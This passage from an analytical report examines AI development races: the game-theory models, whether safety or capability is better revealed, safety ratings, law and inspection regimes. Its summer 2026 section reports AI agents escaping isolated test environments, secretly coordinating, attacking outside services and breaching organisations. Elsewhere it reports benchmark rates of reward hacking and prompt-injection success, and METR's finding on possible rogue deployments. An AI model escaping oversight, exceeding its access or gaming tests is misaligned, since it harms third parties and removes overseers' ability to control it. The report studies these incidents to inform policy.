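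The followers' choices suggest why. In the last round, 19 of the 20 followers in each noisy group acted on the signal they received. This was sensible, because not every leader committed. When 14 out of 20 leaders commit and signals are 90% accurate, a signal that the leader hasn't committed is right 79% of the time. If followers act on signals this accurate, a leader earns an average of 4.48 marks by committing and 3.52 by not committing. Bagwell's argument assumes that the follower is certain what the leader has done before seeing any evidence, and these students were not.

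Developers probably don't have it either, so small errors are unlikely to make their commitments worthless. But the students had only two options, faced no risk of a shared disaster, and knew exactly how reliable their signals were. A developer judging a rival's precautions might be wrong far more than 10% of the time, and might not know how often.

### When two copiers misread each other

Errors are more damaging when developers respond to each other round after round. In an invented example, two of the copiers from the previous section, A and B, both start out careful. In round 2, B mistakes A's careful work for careless work. The table compares what happens next under copying and under a more forgiving rule, where a developer cuts corners only after seeing its rival do so twice in a row.

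| Round | Copier A | Copier B | Forgiving A | Forgiving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 2 | Careful, but B sees carelessness | Careful | Careful, but B sees carelessness | Careful |
| 3 | Careful | Careless | Careful | Careful |
| 4 | Careless | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| 5 | Careful | Careless | Careful | Careful |
| 6 | Careless | Careful | Careful | Careful |

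From round 3, each copier punishes the other for its last punishment. This continues until another misreading, which may bring both back to careful work or leave both careless. If careful and careless work are equally easy to misread, each copier is careless half the time in the long run, even if errors are very rare. If the only possible errors are false alarms, both copiers eventually become careless and stay that way.

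The forgiving rule ignores a single error, but a rival can exploit this. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a rival that cuts corners every second round is never punished and alternates between payoffs of 4 and 3. It averages 3.5 per round, compared with 3 if it always stayed careful.

A developer can avoid this by forgiving at random. Suppose it overlooks one in three of the careless actions it sees and copies the rest. A rival that is always careless then averages 2.67, and one that cuts corners every second round averages 2.5, so a patient rival does better by staying careful. When two developers both follow this rule, a single misreading leads to two careless actions on average before they return to careful work. If 1% of readings are wrong, they are careful about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for strict copiers. Even if 10% are wrong, they are careful about 86% of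 the time.

When information arrives slowly, forgiveness makes deterrence harder, because a developer that waits for a second sign of trouble gives its rival more time to benefit from racing. In the deployment-lag example, suppose each reading of a rival's progress takes 0.05 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm could take 12 readings before responding and still deter its rival from racing, but at a hazard of 0.6 it would have to respond after the first.

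## Is it safer to reveal safety or to reveal capability?

Revealing capability makes some races safer and others more dangerous. In a single-round race, it does the most harm when the developers are nearly level and a small lead decides the winner. In a repeated race, it can help because each developer can check that the other is still holding back. No published model seems to compare visible safety with hidden safety in the same way. A worked example under the 2013 rules suggests that revealing safety does more good than revealing capability, but only if a developer can commit to the safety level its rival sees.

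### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solved their game for developers who know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first case, in which developers don't know even their own capability, was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

In each version, a developer considers cutting its safety level s by a small amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity. But if the developer would have won anyway, the cut only makes its victory more dangerous.

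Suppose there are n developers, nobody knows any capability, and the maximum capability is μ. The cut raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth εes/μ. The developer would have won one time in n without it, so the cut costs ε/n. These are equal when

s = μ/(en)

With two developers, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5.

A developer that knows only its own capability, x, expects to win if all its rivals are weaker. If x is low, it probably wasn't going to win, so cutting safety costs it very little. The equilibrium rule is

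s = x/(1 + e(n − 1))

With the same numbers as before, a developer with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1 and one with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader wants to win with the highest safety level at which the follower won't overtake. This is the overtaking threshold from earlier, D/e, where D is the capability gap, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as enmity. The average gap between the top two developers is μ/(n + 1). If μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is therefore

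1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

Safety levels can't exceed 1 in the other two versions either. The table gives the average chance of disaster in eight cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Maximum capability | Developers | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
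| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Higher enmity and more developers make the race more dangerous in all these cases. But more developers can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk drops from 3% with two developers to 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak developers take risks here, and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

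Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but more knowledge does not always mean more danger. In the first row, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when developers who know their own capability also learn their rival's. The paper's abstract claims that the danger increases the more developers know about each other's capabilities and their own, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that this is too simple. They suggest encouraging developers to share what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it secret otherwise, but they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

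### Why the same information can help or hurt

Two invented pairs of developers show what happens when capabilities become public. The maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. With these values, developers who know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, and those who know only their own capability set their safety level at half of it.

| Capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
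|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.1 and 0.1 | 45% | 0% |

Both developers in the first pair are strong. If neither knows how strong the other is, each expects to win and can be careful. Once they discover that they are almost equally strong, the leader has to drop its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. In the second pair, the leader is only moderately strong and cuts its safety level because its rival might be stronger. When it learns that its rival is far behind, it can take full precautions.

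Whether making capabilities public helps on average depends on how common each kind of pair is. A very dangerous race requires every developer to be weak when capabilities are private, but only requires the top two to be close when they are public. As μ grows, the chance that all n developers are weak falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, while the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ. With two developers, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private capabilities and 9.7% with public ones.

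A developer that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, and stronger developers then have to be less careful to stay ahead of it. Developers that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, avoid both problems because they can't adjust their safety to their position.

### When luck affects who wins

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption in a model with two states, using the smooth contest described earlier. Their "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how much a small lead matters and equals 1/σ in the earlier notation. When m is low, luck matters a lot, and when it is very high, the stronger performer almost always wins.

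In the model, knowing nobody's capability is provably always at least as safe as knowing only one's own. The effect on safety of making both states' capabilities public depends on decisiveness (m). In simulations with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

The switch occurs because luck mainly reduces the danger of close races. Under their payoffs, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity (e) of 0.9, that is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. Luck has the opposite effect when one state is far ahead, because the less careful follower may win. If the gap is 1 and m is 5, the chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with zero if the higher score always wins. But close races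 are the main source of danger when capabilities are public, so the overall risk falls quickly as luck becomes more important.

It falls more slowly when capabilities are private, because most of the danger then comes from weak states. The winner and loser usually differ so much in capability that a little more luck hardly changes their odds, and therefore how careful they want to be.

For two developers, the 2013 formulas also show how much skill has to matter before publicity becomes harmful in a race without luck. If μ is at least 1 + e, public capabilities are more dangerous when

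μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

The limit is about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5, so the comparison reverses between the two halves of the first table. The 2024 article prints a cube in place of the first square, which doesn't agree with the formulas it builds on. At the simulated values of 1.44 and 0.9, the risk is about 49.5% in both conditions when there is no luck. The extra danger from publicity in that simulation therefore appears above a decisiveness of 6 and fades as decisiveness becomes very high.

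Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War examples to illustrate how information about capability can either prevent a race or speed one up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about capability might have prevented this race. In contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind and prompted it to speed up its own satellite programme.

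These cases are weak evidence for the model because they show how quickly states built missiles and satellites, not which precautions they dropped. The outcomes also depended on how people interpreted a demonstration. Khrushchev meant his boast to persuade the United States to give up, but it made the United States compete harder.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved very little. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. The 2023 working version of the article concludes that it is safer for capabilities to be public early in a race and private near the end. That policy would be hard to follow because developers can't forget what they learned earlier,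 and a rival that suddenly becomes secretive may seem about to win.

### Capability as a record of behaviour

Visible capability has a different role in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, where firms find it easier to keep pacing if they can see each other's progress. The results don't conflict, because "capability" means something different in each game.

In the 2013 game, each developer's capability is drawn at random before anyone chooses a safety level, so it reveals nothing about how the developer has behaved. A leader that learns its rival's capability knows how much safety it has to drop to stay ahead, and the game ends before anyone can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. If one firm's capability rises faster than the pace both had been keeping, the other knows that the firm has sped up and can race in response.

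If progress stayed hidden forever, that threat would disappear, and the firms could no longer sustain pacing between the theorem's two cutoffs. Above the upper cutoff, they could still pace together, because neither would gain by racing alone.

In the working version of their article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for this difference. They note that information could play another role in a dynamic race where agreements are possible, because states could make their behaviour depend on each other's. They leave that case, and the question of whether states would voluntarily disclose their capabilities, to future research.

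In a real race, the same disclosure could have both effects. Suppose two companies have agreed to slow down, and an evaluator reports that the follower's best internal system is almost as good as the leader's. The leader learns that the race is close, which gives it a reason to cut safety. It also learns whether the follower has kept to the agreed pace. Knowing whether the follower cheated may matter more if the leader expects a long rivalry, because it would have time to respond. The closeness of the race probably matters more if the leader expects someone to win everything within weeks.

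Knowing capabilities may also make it easier to reach an agreement. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The clause takes effect only if every developer signs. It reduces the advantage of winning over losing, so it works like lower enmity.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.1, enmity is 0.5 and each developer values donated profits three-quarters as much as profits it keeps. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, a pledge of about 84% of the prize lets the leader take full precautions. The payoffs rise to 0.79 and 0.71, so both gain by signing.

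Bova and colleagues find that when everyone's capability is public, developers are often willing to accept a wider range of clauses than before anyone knew who was ahead. So revealing capability, which would make an unregulated race more dangerous, could also make developers more willing to sign an agreement that makes the race safer. This depends on the winner keeping its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

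### When a warning looks like a tactic

A developer can also reveal evidence that the technology is dangerous without revealing its own safety level or capability. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

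One of the model's two main results is that labs can get stuck in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it demands such strong evidence before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead the labs to act together. The other result is that a lab can damage trust in shared evidence by disclosing only the parts that make the danger look worse.

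Selective disclosure is a problem because it makes an alarming test result weaker evidence of serious danger. In an invented example, a danger is equally likely to be serious or mild, and a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 20% if it is mild. If a lab runs one test and always reports the result, an alarming result should raise its rival's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 50% to 80%. But if the rival knows that the lab ran five independent tests and would show only the worst, the same result should raise its estimate only to about 60%, because at least one of the five would probably have been alarming even if the danger were mild.

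If the rival can run a test itself and also gets an alarming result, its estimate rises from 60% to about 86%. This fits the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. But if checking the evidence requires a system almost as powerful as the one that produced it, the rivals best able to believe a warning may also be those in the closest race, who have the most to gain from cutting corners in the 2013 game.

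Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a limited disaster that convinces developers the technology is more dangerous than they thought. In its winner-takes-all model, such a disaster makes little difference unless it also changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. A developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's may speed up, since it now has more reason to prevent the rival from winning.

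### Comparing the four cases

A full answer would compare four races that differ only in whether developers can see safety, capability, both or neither. No published model appears to do this, although one may exist in such a fast-growing literature. Gan, summarising related models in November 2026, mentions hidden capabilities but not hidden safety levels. The developers in *To regulate or not* respond to each other's safety, but they all have the same underlying speed, so there are no differences in capability to reveal. A disaster in that model also harms only the developer that cut corners.

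Consider an example with two developers, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5. If neither developer knows its own or the other's capability, and neither can see the other's safety level, the 2013 rules imply that each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If capabilities stay unknown but one developer publicly and irrevocably chooses its safety level first, that developer does best by committing to full safety. Its rival responds with a safety level of about 0.91, which gives the rival a two-thirds chance of winning. Cutting safety further would raise that chance, but the added danger would outweigh the gain. The overall chance of disaster falls to about 6%. The first developer's expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.64 and its rival's to 0.77.

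If capabilities are public but safety levels are not, the chance of disaster is 67%. If the leader can also commit first to a visible safety level, it gives up the race when the capability gap is below 0.2 and otherwise is as careful as it can be without losing its lead. The average risk of disaster is then about 20%. If the follower commits first instead, it can choose a safety level high enough for the leader to win with full precautions, and there is no disaster.

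The table shows these figures alongside the published results. The figures and everything about visible safety in the last two rows are inferences from the 2013 rules.

| What developers can see | What published models prove | Chance of disaster in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | In a single round, not knowing even one's own capability is at least as safe as knowing it. In a repeated race, permanent secrecy prevents pacing between the two cutoffs. | 50%, or 78% if each knows its own capability |
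| Capability only | In a single round, this is safer or more dangerous than private capability, depending on decisiveness. In a repeated race, it can sustain pacing between the cutoffs. | 67% |
| Safety only | No result that isolates this case | 6% if one developer commits first; 50% if both can keep revising |
| Both | No result that compares this case with the other three | 20% if the leader commits first and 0% if the follower does; 67% if both can keep revising |

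In this example, visible safety helps only because one developer has made a commitment. If both can keep revising their safety levels until neither wants to change, they end up at the same levels as if safety were hidden. Capability, however, is fixed here, and it changes the result as soon as developers learn it. The example also has only two developers, and a third could undo the benefit of a commitment, as it did earlier.

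Developers may find it difficult to reveal one kind of information without the other. When each developer knows only its own capability, stronger developers choose higher safety levels. With the numbers above, the rule is s = x/1.5, so a rival that discovered a hidden safety level of 0.2 could infer a capability of 0.3. A developer that expected its rival to see its safety level might choose a different level to look stronger or weaker, and the 2013 equilibrium would no longer apply.

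Anyone who knows a developer's capability and sees its score in the 2013 game can also work out its safety level, because the score is capability minus safety level. The leader in the first example had a capability of 0.8 and a score of −0.1, so its safety level was 0.9. In a real race, a rough equivalent would be to compare a company's computing power and staff with the progress of its internal systems. Surprisingly fast progress for those resources might mean that the company had cut its precautions, or that its researchers had found a better method.

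## Can a real developer's safety level be observed?

Outsiders can see some of what a developer spends on safety and some of the precautions it takes, but they can't see how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Most race models assume developers know this probability, but events in 2026 suggest that real developers may not. Coarser facts, such as whether a developer has stopped training new systems, are much easier to check and are sometimes enough.

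### Inputs, practices and outcomes

In the 2013 game, the safety level is both the speed that a developer gives up and the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Every developer that gives up the same amount of speed therefore gets the same amount of safety. A real developer might lose six months to precautions that achieve little, or find a precaution that takes little time and removes most of the danger.

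A real safety level has at least three parts:

| Part | Examples | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Safety staff, computing power spent on safety, months of delay | What the developer discloses, and delays to products it has announced |
| Practices | Testing, security, rules for releasing a system | Published policies and test results |
| Outcome | The probability of a disaster | Failures, once they have happened and someone has reported them |

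A developer in a race model responds to how much safety its rival's precautions achieve. A follower considering overtaking needs to know how likely the leader's AI is to be safe, and a free-rider needs to know how much its rival's precautions have reduced the shared risk.

Knowing a developer's practices isn't enough to work out how many of the systems it releases are dangerous. Suppose two developers publish the same policy, which is to test every system and release only those that pass. No safe system fails either developer's test, and 20% of each developer's systems are dangerous. If one developer's test catches 90% of the dangerous systems, about 2% of the systems it releases are dangerous. If the other's test catches only half, the figure is 11%. If the first developer then moves on to more powerful systems, of which 60% are dangerous, its figure rises to 13% under the same policy and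 with the same test.

Observers can't learn much about rare disasters from a clean record either. If a developer has made 20 releases without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the risk was below 1%, the developer would need about 300 clean releases, all carrying the same risk.

### What the ratings measure

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit, collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models discussed earlier.

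*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for handling catastrophic risks from their most advanced AI. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, checked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%.

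Both groups rated the five companies in the table. The institute's overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Institute: overall | Institute: safety frameworks | Institute: existential safety | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | F | 21% |
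| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | 16% |

The two ratings are the same in how they order every pair of companies except Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one percentage point apart in the second rating. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead because its framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own experts did the scoring. The ratings also cover different periods. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which contained a pledge to pause that the company dropped in February 2026.

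Even a reliable ranking wouldn't provide the numerical safety levels that a race model requires. In the earlier overtaking example, the follower overtakes a leader with a safety level of 0.6 but not one with a level of 0.2. Knowing only that the leader is safer than the follower doesn't settle which case applies. No one can convert a C+ into a probability, either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

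Both groups depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues note that a careful company with a brief framework may score too low, and that a company may make impressive commitments mainly for its reputation. They cite xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

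Openness is different from safety, and it can change quickly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, and the average score was 41. Among the six companies scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to the top. Part of this change may come from the index itself, since the researchers revised the indicators and made several stricter in 2025.

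Testing the models directly comes closer to measuring outcomes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that compares models on 17 benchmarks. In tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting instructions that attackers hid in material it read. These attacks succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model.

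One Google model therefore had one of the worst results in one test, while a different Google model had the best result in another. A rival that wanted to assign Google a single safety level would have to decide which models and which failures mattered most. It's also unclear how the rates of particular failures in these tests relate to the chance of a disaster.

### Reports by developers and evaluators

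A system card, or model card, is a document published with a new model that describes the model's abilities, limits and testing. Stelling and colleagues decided not to score these documents because their depth varies even between models from the same company. A test described in a card may also have been a one-time experiment.

Outside evaluators can see more than a system card shows. In the joint assessment mentioned earlier, METR's staff studied the most capable internal models at four companies. The main finding, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

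METR also said that, except where the full report noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Statements like this let a developer's rivals learn the main finding without seeing the secrets behind it, provided that they trust the evaluator. In this case the main finding was a warning about AI companies generally, so a developer would have learned little from it about whether one rival was more careful than another.

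### What the law requires

By December 2026, the main legal requirements concerned what developers write down. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which must also cover systems they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but rivals can't respond to a framework that only the office sees.

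More state rules are coming. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal news site Mondaq reported in April 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts the relevant parts of all three state laws as background for their grading.

Audits could close one of the gaps in the ratings, because an auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised. But a company can keep every promise in a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company would get credit under their own method even if it set its danger thresholds too high to catch a dangerous system in time.

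Fines for breaking a framework may also encourage companies to promise less. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause" faces much less legal risk if it carries on. Most companies in the 2025 rating already used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like these. A legal minimum standard would weaken this incentive, because a company couldn't escape it by rewriting its own policy.

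### The failures of summer 2026

The think tank IFP recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI model host Hugging Face. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

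The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so for a week after the attack ended it lacked an important fact about its own safety.

The new safety index had been public since at least 7 July, the date of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In that index, experts had ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Yet OpenAI didn't recognise this danger until after its victim had gone public.

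The outsiders had seen part of the problem, however. The Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a system internally before using it widely. METR came even closer to identifying the problem. Using access that the institute's experts didn't have, it concluded that internal agents could plausibly act without human knowledge. Neither organisation could say how likely such a failure was or which company would have it first.

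On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had published a system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the disclosure. The earliest breach went undisclosed for more than three months, but Anthropic may have found it sooner, so that gap is only an upper limit on how long it was unaware.

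At least one of these breaches therefore happened before 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. It was part of Anthropic's safety record, but the experts had no way of knowing about it when they ranked the company first overall. IFP notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has reported a similar incident.

The number of incidents would be a poor safety score to use instead, because these failures happened during tests, and testing is itself a precaution. A developer that never gave its agents a difficult cybersecurity test, or never investigated its old test logs, would have had no such incidents to report. Penalising developers for every reported failure would therefore discourage them from running these tests and checking their logs.

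### When developers don't know their own safety level

In most race models, developers choose their safety levels directly, whereas real developers choose inputs and practices and then estimate the resulting safety level. This uncertainty alone makes little difference in the 2013 game. Expected payoffs there are proportional to the winner's safety level, so a developer can use its average estimate and choose as before.

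A mistake that both developers share is more dangerous. In the safest equilibrium of the report's first example, the leader is at 0.5 and the follower at 0.2. Suppose precautions work only 60% as well as both developers believe. This reduces every expected payoff in the same proportion, so neither would change its choice even if it discovered the mistake. But the chance of disaster is 70%, while they believe it is 50%. Seeing each other's precautions perfectly would not correct the error, because neither knows how well the precautions work.

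This also limits what a developer can commit to. It can bind itself to run certain tests or delay a release for six months, because it controls those things, but not to a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. A rival deciding how to respond has to make its own estimate of what the tests or the delay will achieve, and the two developers may reasonably disagree.

### Rewarding what can be seen

When customers, investors or regulators reward visible precautions, a developer has a reason to move effort away from precautions that nobody can see. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which are harder to measure. They showed that paying a fixed wage can then be better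 than rewarding the part that is easy to measure.

In an invented AI example, a developer divides one unit of effort between visible work, v, such as published evaluations, and hidden work, h, such as monitoring its own agents. The chance of avoiding disaster is

0.2 + 0.4(2v − v²) + 0.4(2h − h²)

Both kinds of work are equally useful and have diminishing returns. If the developer values survival at 1 and nobody rewards it for visible work, it splits its effort equally between the two kinds, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 80%.

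Suppose outsiders pay the developer 0.48 for each unit of visible work. The developer then raises visible work from 0.5 to 0.8 and cuts hidden work from 0.5 to 0.2. Its rating improves, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 73%. A rival that assumed hidden work had increased as much as visible work would estimate the chance at 97%.

The result depends on total effort being fixed. Suppose instead that the developer can expand its safety work, but its payoff falls by 0.2 times the square of the total. Without the reward, it still chooses 0.5 each of visible and hidden work. With the reward, it raises visible work to 0.95 and cuts hidden work only to 0.35, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 83%. Rewarding visible safety work can therefore help if the money and staff come from outside the safety budget, but it is more likely to backfire if the same few experts have to write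 the reports and secure the systems.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and that the first four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems neared dangerous limits. This pattern could fit the example, but both changes are visible, so they don't show that hidden work has fallen. Legal requirements may explain the fuller frameworks, and competition may explain the changes to the pledges.

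Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing what to examine after the developer has done the work. If the developer in the example can't tell whether its evaluations or its monitoring will count towards its rating, it has less reason to neglect either. This works only if the auditors can examine hidden work, which a panel reading public documents can't do. Employees can also see hidden work, and IFP recommends that the US Congress pass legal protections for people who report problems inside AI companies.

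### When a coarse fact is enough

An observer may be able to judge a developer's safety well enough without measuring a probability. In some race models, a developer needs to know only whether its rival is holding back. The states in Roussel and colleagues' model either race or pause, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond to each other's progress. In cases like these, an outsider could check whether a company has stopped training more powerful systems.

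Checking whether a developer is doing a forbidden training run is far easier than estimating a small risk of disaster. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 AI chips and is secretly using a tenth of them for such a run. An inspector who picks 50 chips at random, and can tell what each one is doing, will miss the run only about once in 200 inspections. But if the company also has 10,000 undeclared chips, the inspector won't find them by checking declared chips, no matter how many.

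A pause also has to be defined before anyone can check it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if companies in several countries stop together on the same verifiable terms. But their proposals don't define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. An inspector would need to know, for example, whether a company could keep improving a model it had already trained.

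Verifying that a developer has paused training would also reveal little about how safe its existing systems are. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so stopping training the week before wouldn't have prevented the attack. Rivals can infer from a verified pause that they can slow down without falling further behind, but not how much shared risk remains.

### Inspectors inside the company

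*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, computer code and records of computer use, but couldn't change anything. They could question employees and use AI to search the records for possible violations.

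Choussat and Khoja argue that most of this information already exists, because AI companies record experiments and often their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most computing power and check whether any were capability research. They could also check whether a company kept to limits on how long its AI agents worked without supervision. Choussat and Khoja compare this to nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads.

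Choussat and Khoja address the three main difficulties with inspections. Inspectors would see trade secrets, but these already leak when employees change jobs, and a determined state could steal them anyway. A country might hide a whole project, but few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips each country had declared. They could also check satellite images and electricity use. If a country refused to admit inspectors, its rival could still slow it down through export controls or sabotage.

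Inspections could help a follower catch up if they reveal more than spies already know, and in the 2013 game a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous. Counting chips seems more promising, but it depends on complete records, including for chips sold before the agreement. Sabotage could slow a rival, but it wouldn't show how careful the rival was, and it might make both sides more hostile. The proposal is an argument from existing methods and includes no report of a trial.

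Inspectors would also miss some of the same problems as the developer, because they would rely largely on monitoring systems the company already runs. OpenAI's own systems didn't lead it to its agents until a week after the attack. Inspectors could probably tell whether a company had broken a ban on large training runs, but they would find it much harder to tell whether 1,200 agents had found a way to talk to each other.

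IFP puts more emphasis on new technology. It recommends that a US government centre for AI standards work with industry to develop tools for verifying how AI companies use their computers, with test sites, prize competitions and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. Such tools might let a company prove that it was keeping to an agreement without revealing its trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja accept that a determined government could fool current tools, perhaps by disguising a training run as something else, but they think using inspectors makes it unnecessary to wait for better ones.

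IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power in other countries without their cooperation. But a government that learned of a foreign pause through spying might not want to reveal how it knew, so the companies deciding whether to slow down might never see the evidence.

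## Do people in experiments answer caution with caution?

Many people do, although they tend to cooperate slightly less than others do. In public-goods experiments, about half of the participants contribute more when others contribute more, even though they would earn more by contributing nothing. In a 2026 experiment modelled on an AI race, players were more likely to work safely after their rival had worked safely. But they could see each other's choices throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment what difference that made.

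### The contribution table

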